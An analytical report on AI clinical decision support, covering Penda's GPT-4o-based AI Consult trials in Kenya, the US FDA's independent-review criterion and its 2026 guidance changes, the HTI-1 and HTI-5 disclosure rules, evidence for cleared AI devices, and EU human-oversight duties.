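Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it runs without the clinician pressing a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The clinician fills in the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. Each time she finishes a field and moves on, the record system sends everything entered so far to the model, GPT-4o, with instructions that include a summary of clinical guidelines. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

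| Color | What the clinician sees | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green: no concern | A check mark | 21% | 34% |
| Yellow: moderate concern | A bell that she may open | 35% | 54% |
| Red: safety-critical concern | A pop-up that she must acknowledge | 46% | 68% |

The last two columns show how often physicians who later read the notes found an error, grouped by the final color for that part of the visit. Both columns include visits by clinicians without the tool, where the software logged the colors but didn't display them.

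A red warning is an interruptive alert but not a hard stop. If one appears for an unnecessary antibiotic, the clinician can remove the drug, and the model checks the revised plan. She can also acknowledge the warning and keep the prescription. Clinicians remain responsible for every diagnosis, prescription and referral.

Like Quick Medical Reference, AI Consult guards against over-reliance by letting clinicians reason first. But they work entirely without its help only at the start of a visit, because a warning about the patient's history can suggest a diagnosis before they have entered their own.

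Penda added the green check mark because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear, but they could easily mistake it for approval of the plan. Physicians found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended with a green mark for treatment, so a clinician who stopped checking the plan when she saw one would miss many errors.

Penda also uses the colors to limit alert fatigue, so the software interrupts clinicians only for serious problems. Penda sets the thresholds by giving the model examples of each color. Missing vital signs trigger a red warning, for instance, because a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Early versions also showed red for gaps in the patient's history. These warnings were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required far more note-taking than usual at the clinics, so Penda relaxed the rule.

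Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back. Checking too early also caused trouble. In one test version, acknowledging a red warning triggered a check of the next field before the clinician had finished writing it, which produced another red warning.

Red warnings were still common after these changes. At the start of the 2025 study, about 45% of visits had at least one first check that was red. Some clinicians complained of alert fatigue, and one reported getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything.

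### The 2025 study

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. The comparison included 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 without it. The total, 39,579, is 270 fewer than the 39,849 in the study's abstract.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main study period, which began on March 1, diagnostic errors were 16.0% less common with the tool (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%), and treatment errors were 12.7% less common (6.8% to 18.3%).

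The study also reports how many visits with the tool it takes to avoid one error, 18.1 for diagnosis and 13.9 for treatment. Write *n* for this number and *r* for the relative reduction. Then

error rate without the tool = 1/(*nr*).

Diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Even when clinicians had the tool, the panel judged the treatment flawed for about half of patients.

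Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain (*P* = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients whose medication the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those with appropriate medication, so patients' answers may also have reflected whether they got the treatment they wanted.

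### What coaching added

In the first weeks, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with at least one serious (red) warning unresolved, whether or not clinicians had access to the tool. For clinicians without access, this counts warnings that were hidden from them. Penda's managers reviewed the warnings, found most of them sound and began promoting the tool in March.

Respected colleagues at each clinic showed clinicians how to use the tool and coached them every week. Managers found that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and taught them to write during the visit so that a warning could still change the prescription. Each clinician also saw how her own rate of unresolved red warnings compared with her colleagues' rates. By the end of the study, the rate had fallen to 20% in the AI group but was still about 40% in the other group.

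Treatment errors were 4.3% less common with the tool during the first month and 12.7% less common in the main period. Korom and colleagues credit active promotion for the improvement. Promotion probably helped, but Penda did not randomly assign anyone to coaching, and it also improved the software during the first month, when slow responses had kept warnings from appearing in time. The difference between the two periods is also uncertain, since a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a *P* value of about 0.07.

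Coaching can also put pressure on clinicians to agree with the model. Clinicians were free to reject a warning, but their managers counted how often they did. By the end, at least a tenth of clinicians resolved every red warning, which is a good result only if every warning was right. A clinician could also clear a warning by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's care.

Clinicians also appeared to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which a first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Clinicians may have started avoiding common mistakes before the model could point them out, which would be the opposite of deskilling. They may also have learned what kind of notes the model accepts. Testing them without the tool would help show whether their clinical judgment had improved.

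### Better notes or better care

OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis, and many of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* notes that the study was a preprint that had not completed peer review. Random assignment and blinding the raters to the groups offer some protection against bias, but the raters could judge only what clinicians had written.

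AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note had about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. If two clinicians both ask about a child's vomiting and give the same treatment, but only the one with the tool records the question, her care will look better to raters reading the notes. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, as one would expect if documentation explained part of the effect. Documentation is a less obvious explanation for the decline in inappropriate prescriptions, because the raters could see the prescriptions in both groups' notes.

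The raters also often disagreed with one another. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, so it is less worrying than a shared preference for fuller notes.

Korom and colleagues respond that they trained the raters and gave them reference examples, and that ratings by two OpenAI models agreed with the physicians' ratings more often than the physicians agreed with each other. By the ratings of one of these models, GPT-4.1, the AI group had 21.5% fewer treatment errors, a larger reduction than by the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the difference may be because a language model had also judged the notes during the visit, so clinicians had in effect written for a similar model.

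The study also cannot rule out harm from the tool. Staff filed 12 safety reports, and Penda's reviewers found none in which the model's advice had created a new risk. In three of the 12 cases, the model failed to suggest a safer alternative, and one of these involved a drug that patients should not take in early pregnancy. But staff can report only the problems they notice, and the harmful advice in the first version was found through a systematic review of notes.

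Two of the reports were about patients who died. A young adult with chest pain saw a clinician who did not have the tool, and the software logged several red warnings without showing them. An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen saw a clinician who had the tool, and the model recommended oxygen. Red warnings did not yet appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

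### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, designed to measure the effect on patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

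The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

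The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, but neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted result establishes a benefit. The reversal probably happened because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. NPR reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures," but this is the adjusted estimate, not a fall in the number of failures.

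Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. But the trial found no clear improvement in several more specific measures, including correct antibiotic use, unnecessary malaria drugs and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement. Still, the lack of clear improvement on these measures adds to the doubt about how much of the higher rating reflects better care, especially since clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes.

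The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and clinicians often did not follow good advice. The physicians rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The physicians considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Relying on the model too little seems to have been a bigger problem in this trial than relying on it too much.

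The researchers offer several reasons why a benefit might not have shown up. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, which left less room for improvement, and 14 days may be too short for some benefits to appear. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, adds that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up on their own. The control group may also have learned from AI Consult before the trial, because all the clinics had offered the first version in 2024 and the trial began four days after the 2025 study ended.

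The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Write *p* for the average risk in the two groups and *d* for the difference between them. With their allowance for differences between clinicians and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect,

total patients needed ≈ 48*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

Detecting a halving takes about 7,000 patients, before allowing for dropouts. Detecting a reduction of a quarter takes about 33,000, and a reduction of a tenth about 224,000. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior researcher, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

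Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it might be able to run a trial of that size, but about half of the clinicians would have to work without the tool. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that the 2025 results had changed the standard of care the company expects: "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this."

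## United States law: the independent-review test

Penda's clinicians can read AI Consult's reason for each warning and then decide for themselves. In the United States, this ability helps determine whether software is legally a medical device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. One of them, independent review, requires that a health professional can examine the basis of a recommendation and so does not rely primarily on it.

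Congress added the section through the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016. Software that meets all four criteria is non-device CDS, which companies can sell without FDA authorization. Companies judge for themselves whether their products qualify. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that misinterpreting the criteria can have significant commercial and enforcement consequences.

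The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, whose current version dates from January 29, 2026, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance is not binding, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute. The examples in the table come from the FDA.

| Criterion | Software that meets it | Software that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | Uses a single blood glucose result from a laboratory | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
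| 2. Displays, analyzes or prints medical information | Uses a radiologist's written report | Uses genetic data with no established relevance to the diagnosis |
| 3. Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Ranks treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
| 4. Is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations | Ranks cancer drugs and supplies the studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without the full study reports |

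Under the first criterion, software that marks mammograms or colonoscopy video is a device, however carefully a clinician reviews the marks. The rule on patterns is harder to apply. A program may use the average daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease, but hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings are a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling.

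The third criterion excludes software for patients and software that replaces or directs the professional's judgment. Ordinary drug alerts meet this criterion. The FDA's examples include warnings about drug interactions, allergies, duplicate orders, and giving a non-selective beta blocker, such as propranolol, to a patient with asthma. The kinds of alert that clinicians override nine times out of ten can therefore fall outside device regulation.

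### What clinicians should be able to examine

The FDA recommends that companies provide four kinds of information so that clinicians can independently review the software's recommendations. It illustrates the four kinds with a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure.

| Information | What the FDA recommends | Kidney-failure example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended use, users and patients | The decision is not urgent, and the users have the time and training to understand the guidelines |
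| Inputs | The medical information required, how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it must be | Diagnosis, test results and demographics, with requirements for data quality |
| Algorithm and validation | A plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies | The names of the practice guidelines that the program follows, with evidence for them |
| The individual patient | Relevant facts about the patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected data | How the patient matches the guidelines, and whether any expected input was missing |

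The FDA recommends that a company explain the algorithm's general approach, such as a statistical model, an expert panel or machine learning. The company should describe the data well enough for a clinician to judge whether they represent her patients, for instance in sex, ethnicity and type of illness. It should also report how the software performed in clinical studies and for which groups its performance is untested or varies widely. The FDA applies these recommendations to proprietary software too. It wants the most important information presented first, with further detail available to clinicians who want it.

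Two of the FDA's examples have almost the same design, but only one is a device. The cancer program in the first table searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved drugs for the patient. It gives the clinician the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression program also ranks approved treatments using a database of studies, but it is a device because it lacks the full reports and does not identify the closest matches.

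Another program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the radiologist's report and the patient's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The decision is not urgent, and the users are qualified. But the program does not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record or which variables influenced the recommendation. The company also does not say whether the development and validation data were independent, or give details on features such as breast density. The FDA concludes that a clinician cannot independently review the basis for the recommendation, so this program is also a device.

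In these examples, the FDA decides based on documentation and does not compare the programs' accuracy. A well-documented program may therefore be exempt even if it is less accurate than a poorly documented one that can be a device. This makes sense if clinicians use the documentation to detect the less accurate program's errors, but otherwise the exemption gives patients little protection.

### Why urgent decisions fail the test

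Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the independent-review criterion. The FDA reasons that clinicians lack time for review and are more prone to automation bias under pressure. The FDA also considers how automated the software is.

The FDA's examples of devices include a sepsis alarm and a program that uses a radiologist's findings and other facts about a stroke patient to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke center. The program does not analyze images itself, and a clinician may be able to follow its logic, but she would have to do so while the patient's brain is losing blood supply.

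For such software, the FDA's review before sale partly makes up for the review clinicians have no time to do. Yet the 2026 clearance of Bayesian Health's sepsis flag includes an instruction that clinicians not rely on it alone. The two positions are compatible if clinicians check the patient instead of the algorithm. A doctor can measure blood pressure, look for an infection and order a lactate test without knowing how the software reached its result. She has no comparable way to find out whether the software works poorly for patients like hers, so someone else has to test that beforehand.

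### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 guidance

After drafts in 2017 and 2019, the FDA published its first final guidance on the four criteria in September 2022. The FDA interpreted the recommendation criterion narrowly. Software had to offer options rather than a specific answer about a patient, and the FDA counted a probability or risk score for a particular disease as a specific answer. Software for time-critical decisions also failed the criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 guidance drew criticism.

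This reading could reward companies for making their advice less direct. A program that recommended the one suitable antibiotic would be a device, while a program that listed it above two inferior ones might be exempt.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on software that gives a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output. It still considers such an output to fail the recommendation criterion, so the software remains a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the requirements that legally apply. The FDA could withdraw this policy by revising its guidance again, but only Congress can change the four criteria.

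The new guidance also moved the restriction on urgent decisions. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency no longer considers urgency under the recommendation criterion but still considers it under independent review. The January 6 text kept the old wording in at least one place, and an article in the National Law Review suggested this might be an oversight. The FDA deleted that wording on January 29 and called the change a minor correction.

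Moving the restriction makes little difference to most urgent software. Enforcement discretion covers only programs that meet the independent-review criterion, and in one passage the FDA flatly says that time-sensitive software does not meet it. In another passage, however, the FDA lists urgency as a factor it "considers" along with the level of automation. A company with a borderline product could cite the second passage to argue for a case-by-case decision.

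Lawyers disagree on how much has changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while DLA Piper sees a notable departure from the earlier guidance. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the statute and its criteria have not changed, but a company whose software gives a single answer may no longer need to seek clearance.

The FDA also appears to interpret "only one option is clinically appropriate" loosely, accepting software that selects one option even where a specialist might have offered two. In one of its examples, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although doctors can often choose among several suitable drugs. In another, software assigns a patient with chronic back pain either to conservative treatment or to a spine surgeon, a choice on which reasonable doctors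 could disagree for many patients. The guidance does not explain how a company should establish that no other option is appropriate.

### Predicting a heart attack in years or in 24 hours

The FDA's clearest example of how it treats risk scores is a program that predicts future cardiovascular events. The program meets the first two criteria because its inputs, such as blood pressure and smoking history, are ordinary medical information and not continuous readings. It fails the recommendation criterion because it gives a specific prediction. The FDA nevertheless applies enforcement discretion, because it treats the prediction as the only clinically appropriate output and a clinician has time to review it.

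If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains under the FDA's oversight. Faruq and Deoras write that this version fails the independent-review criterion. A family doctor who sees a raised long-term risk can check the inputs, discuss statins and see the patient again next month, but a doctor who sees a high risk for the next day has to decide at once whether to send the patient to a hospital.

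In reality, the two programs would also have to solve different problems. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk over ten years and the risk is the same every day. Then

risk per day = 1 − (1 − 0.10)<sup>1/3,650</sup> ≈ 0.003%, or about 1 in 35,000.

If software with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% screened a population with this daily risk, staff would assess about 2,200 patients for each true case. A 24-hour prediction is therefore useful mainly in places such as emergency departments, where far more patients are in immediate danger. Smoking history and weight would help little there, because they hardly change from day to day.

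The boundary is less clear for predictions between a day and several years ahead. Enforcement discretion covers a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not one that predicts death in the hospital from nearly real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. Software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure is also a device, although the FDA does not specify the time frame of the prediction. How clinicians are supposed to use a prediction seems to matter more than the number of days. A 30-day risk score might be exempt from enforcement if doctors use it to plan follow-up visits, but not if a high score means calling an ambulance.

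Applied to the kinds of software in the earlier cases, the 2026 guidance gives roughly these results:

| Software | Probable status in the United States | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about propranolol and asthma | Non-device CDS, if the clinician can review the basis | It matches the patient's record to accepted drug information |
| Ten-year heart-risk score like QRISK2 | Device under enforcement discretion, if the clinician can review the basis | It gives one prediction for a decision that is not urgent |
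| Sepsis alarm | Regulated device | It supports an urgent decision |
| Marks on a mammogram | Regulated device | It analyzes an image |
| Language model that checks a visit, like AI Consult | Uncertain | It depends on the advice, the urgency and how well the clinician can review the basis |

The guidance does not mention language models. A company that sells one as a general medical adviser would struggle to specify the patients, the required inputs and the studies that validate its answers, because clinicians can ask it almost anything. The model can write a reason for each answer, but that reason may not reflect how the model produced it. A narrower product that matches a patient's record to a named guideline and displays the relevant passage would be much closer to the FDA's examples of exempt software.

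### Intended review and actual review

The statute exempts software that is "intended for the purpose of enabling" independent review, but it does not require clinicians to carry out the review. A program therefore has the same legal status at a hospital where doctors read its explanations as at one where they click past them.

This matters because a review can catch errors only if it takes place. Write *o* for the share of recommendations whose basis clinicians examine, and *e* for the chance that the examination exposes an error. Leaving aside errors that clinicians notice in some other way,

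share of wrong recommendations caught = *oe*.

Suppose 50 of a program's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and good documentation lets clinicians find the error in 80% of the wrong recommendations they examine (*e*). If they examine the basis of 60% of all recommendations (*o*), they catch 24 of the 50 errors. If they examine 5%, they catch 2. Following the FDA's recommendations on documentation can raise *e*, but *o* depends largely on the hospital's staffing and habits. Even then, *e* may be low, since image-based explanations did not reduce the harm from biased predictions in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

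Of the four things a reviewer needs, the guidance deals most thoroughly with access to the basis for a recommendation. It largely assumes the time and the skill. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA writes that the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training." The guidance considers urgency one decision at a time, so it would not count the workload of a doctor who gets 100 alerts a day, none of them urgent. The recommendation criterion addresses the authority to refuse by excluding software intended to direct a clinician's judgment, but it does not stop managers from counting how often clinicians reject the advice.

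There are good reasons to base the test on the product's design. A company can control what its software displays but not how many nurses a hospital employs. If the legal test depended on clinicians' behavior, the same program could be a device at one hospital and exempt at another, and its status could change when a ward became busier. Before selling the software, a company also needs to know whether it must apply for clearance.

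Companies could still do more to find out whether review works. The FDA says they may sometimes need usability testing, in which intended users try the software. Such a test could include wrong recommendations, as the experiments with planted errors did, and measure how many the clinicians reject. After launch, a hospital could record how often clinicians open the explanation and how often they reject advice that turns out to be wrong. The guidance does not ask for either measurement.

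### Arguments for and against the 2026 change

The FDA loosened its policy as part of a broader effort to encourage the use of digital health products, especially those with AI, and get them to market faster. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the new guidance allows more products onto the market without FDA review.

The case for the change is strongest for software that applies published formulas. A doctor could calculate a patient's heart risk by hand from a formula in a medical journal. Software that performs the same calculation, displays the inputs and cites the study gives her a result she can verify. Requiring clearance for it would take time and money, and doctors might end up doing the arithmetic themselves and making more mistakes.

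There is also little evidence that a list of options protects patients better than a single answer. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong first choice far more often when it came with four alternatives than when it was the only answer given. The experiment was too limited to show that lists are more dangerous, but it does not support a rule that treats alternatives as a safeguard.

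In the FDA's examples, a clinician should review and finalize the output. But a doctor can easily approve a single, ready-to-sign treatment plan without thinking, especially if she has not yet formed her own view. The new policy thus relies more on clinicians' review without evidence that they will do more of it.

Clinicians also cannot find every fault by reviewing individual patients, as the coding errors in QRISK2 showed. A similar American product could now fall under enforcement discretion. Its documentation might list all the correct inputs even though the installed software fails to recognize some diagnosis codes. The FDA recommends that software indicate missing data, but a program that doesn't recognize a code may treat the patient as not having the disease.

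The government still has some power to act if such software causes harm. The FDA can end its enforcement discretion. For non-device CDS, the Cures Act lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring a type of software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must first give notice and allow comments. Both remedies depend on someone discovering the problem, but makers of exempt software do not have to send the FDA the malfunction reports it requires for regulated devices.

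The guidance applies the same policy to published formulas and to proprietary models that learned patterns from patient data. The change is easy to defend for a published formula that a hospital can recalculate with test patients, but much harder to defend for a proprietary model, because a clinician cannot tell from a summary of the model whether it is right about a particular patient.

### Disclosure rules for predictive tools in patient records

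A separate federal rule required companies that make electronic record systems to disclose information about decision support, whether or not the FDA regulated it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems. Certification is voluntary, but according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products. Medicare's payment rules give health care providers a financial reason to choose them.

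The rule, known as HTI-1, took effect on March 11, 2024, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*. By the end of that year, certified systems had to let users see "source attributes," which are facts about the origin and quality of a decision support tool. For a predictive tool, these include its purpose, inputs, validation and measured performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024) lists established risk scores and large language models among the tools covered. Companies also had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

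The source attributes include who funded the tool's development. In the Practice Fusion case, doctors could have learned from that entry that an opioid manufacturer had paid for the pain alert. The entry would not have shown the marketers' edits, but a doctor who saw the manufacturer's name might have been more skeptical of the treatment menu.

On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed to remove these requirements, which it calls "model cards," as part of a larger deregulation, HTI-5. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports two of ONC's reasons: a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC had little time to observe any benefit, because companies had been required to provide the information for only a year.

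The claim that model cards lack clinical utility is plausible if it means that doctors rarely open one while treating a patient. But the cards can also help the hospital staff who choose and test software. They could check whether a sepsis model had been validated at a hospital like theirs, which would have been useful to the hospitals that adopted the first version of Epic's model.

The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements and the certification criteria for privacy and security. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that ONC received more than 6,400 comments. The final rule, published in October 2026, removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. It kept all the privacy and security criteria but removed the model card requirement.

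Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the HTI-5 final rule removes all source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026. The government expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but that figure covers much more than model cards.

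Some obligations will remain. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises companies to check their customer contracts, applicable FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws. A hospital can therefore still demand the same information before it buys a product. A large health system may have the bargaining power to get it, but a small practice will probably have to accept what the company offers.

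For software that the FDA does not actively regulate, the change makes the independent-review criterion more important. A company that wants the exemption must still enable clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation. But the detailed list of what to disclose is now only nonbinding FDA advice, and no federal official routinely checks the disclosures before the software reaches a hospital.

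### State laws that require review

Several states have placed duties directly on the people who use AI. A Texas law passed in 2025, Senate Bill 1188, allows a health care practitioner to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment only if she follows the Texas Medical Board's standards when reviewing the records it creates. She must also tell patients that she uses it. An Illinois law from the same year bars the use of AI to produce psychotherapy treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them.

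California's Senate Bill 1120 bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision. Another California law, Assembly Bill 3030, requires clinics to include a disclaimer in messages about a patient's health that they create with generative AI, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them.

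These laws go further than the Cures Act because they require someone to do the review. They are hard to enforce, however, because a signature doesn't show whether the reviewer spent ten minutes or two seconds. California's disclaimer rule even gives clinics a reason to prefer a quick signature, since any review that qualifies lets them send the message without a disclaimer. A state could check the quality of review by sampling approved outputs and counting the errors that reviewers missed.

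### How much evidence supports authorized devices

Software that fails the Cures Act criteria may need the FDA's authorization, but that authorization is seldom based on proof that the software improves patients' health. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product may never have been tested for its effect on patients' health.

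In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They followed links from the FDA's web pages to a federal registry of clinical trials and searched for published results.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
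| Results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial whose main outcome was patient-centered | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centered outcomes included death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to function. Of the 34 trials, 28 instead measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health, and 3 measured effects on work processes. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. Only 9 of the 34 reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older patients, so clinicians usually could not find out how a device performed for patients like theirs.

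The search probably missed some relevant trials. It relied on links in the FDA's summaries, some of which were inaccessible, and did not systematically look for unregistered studies. None of the 34 trials was listed as taking place in a single country outside the United States, so the count seems to omit the Swedish MASAI trial, which tested Transpara, even though the FDA has cleared versions of that software. The figure of 3 is therefore the number this search found, and more may exist.

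Even if the search missed nine in ten of the relevant trials, only about 340 devices (a quarter of the total) would have a registered trial, and 30 (about 2%) would have one with a patient-centered main outcome. An earlier count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, lists just six randomized trials for 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023.

A device that has not been tested in a trial may still be useful and safe. Many of these products perform narrow tasks, such as measuring an organ on a scan, for which accuracy may be the most sensible test. Abulibdeh and colleagues also did not compare them with devices without AI, which may have similar gaps. The lack of evidence is more serious for software that influences treatment, because the Yale kidney alert correctly identified a condition but did not improve patients' outcomes.

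Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that companies run a trial with at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and another afterward with at least 2,000 patients and patient-centered outcomes. Even the second trial would be too small for uncommon outcomes, such as treatment failure at Penda.

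## European Union law: the duty of human oversight

European Union law regulates much clinical decision support software as a medical device. It has no equivalent of the United States exemption, which can take software out of device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its advice. If a device contains AI, the AI Act also requires the maker to enable human oversight and the hospital to assign people to carry it out. These duties do not apply yet, and a proposed reform could remove both for medical devices before they take effect.

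### When software becomes a high-risk device

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a summary of official guidance, coverage depends almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does, not on how it works. A dose calculator for treating patients is a medical device, but the same calculator sold only for teaching is not. A general chatbot may also suggest a dose but fall outside the regulation because its maker does not offer it for medical use.

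Rule 11 of the regulation assigns software to a risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless those decisions could seriously harm a patient's health or lead to surgery (class IIb) or could cause death or irreversible harm (class III). Monitoring software is in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

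A hospital might install a tool that recommends chemotherapy doses. Oncologists often base the dose on body surface area, so a patient who measures 1.8 square meters would get 135 milligrams of a drug prescribed at 75 milligrams per square meter. The tool, which was trained on data from past patients, also uses kidney function and blood counts, and it recommends 108 milligrams, 20% less.

Too high a dose can kill the patient and too low a dose can let the cancer grow, so the tool probably belongs in class III. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports that the official guidance considers how important the information is to the decision and how ill the patient is. This tool ranks high on both. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, says that an app for choosing and dosing such drugs was in class I under the previous law.

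From class IIa upward, the maker needs approval from a notified body, an independent organization that assesses devices. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product requires such an outside assessment. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) notes that most AI devices that need a notified body are therefore high-risk, but that the AI Act does not change their device class.

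A calculator that only multiplies a dose by surface area is still a device, but it probably does not count as AI. Other software can count as AI even if it does not learn from data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the AI Act, lists expert systems such as MYCIN among the types of AI. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

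### What the maker must build in

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, requires the maker of a high-risk system to ensure that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The maker can build safeguards into the software, specify safeguards for the hospital to implement, or do both. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

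The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. An oncologist who sees only "108 mg" cannot tell whether the tool responded to poor kidney function or to a mistyped weight. If the screen also shows the standard dose of 135 mg, each adjustment and the test result that prompted it, she can check the recommendation.

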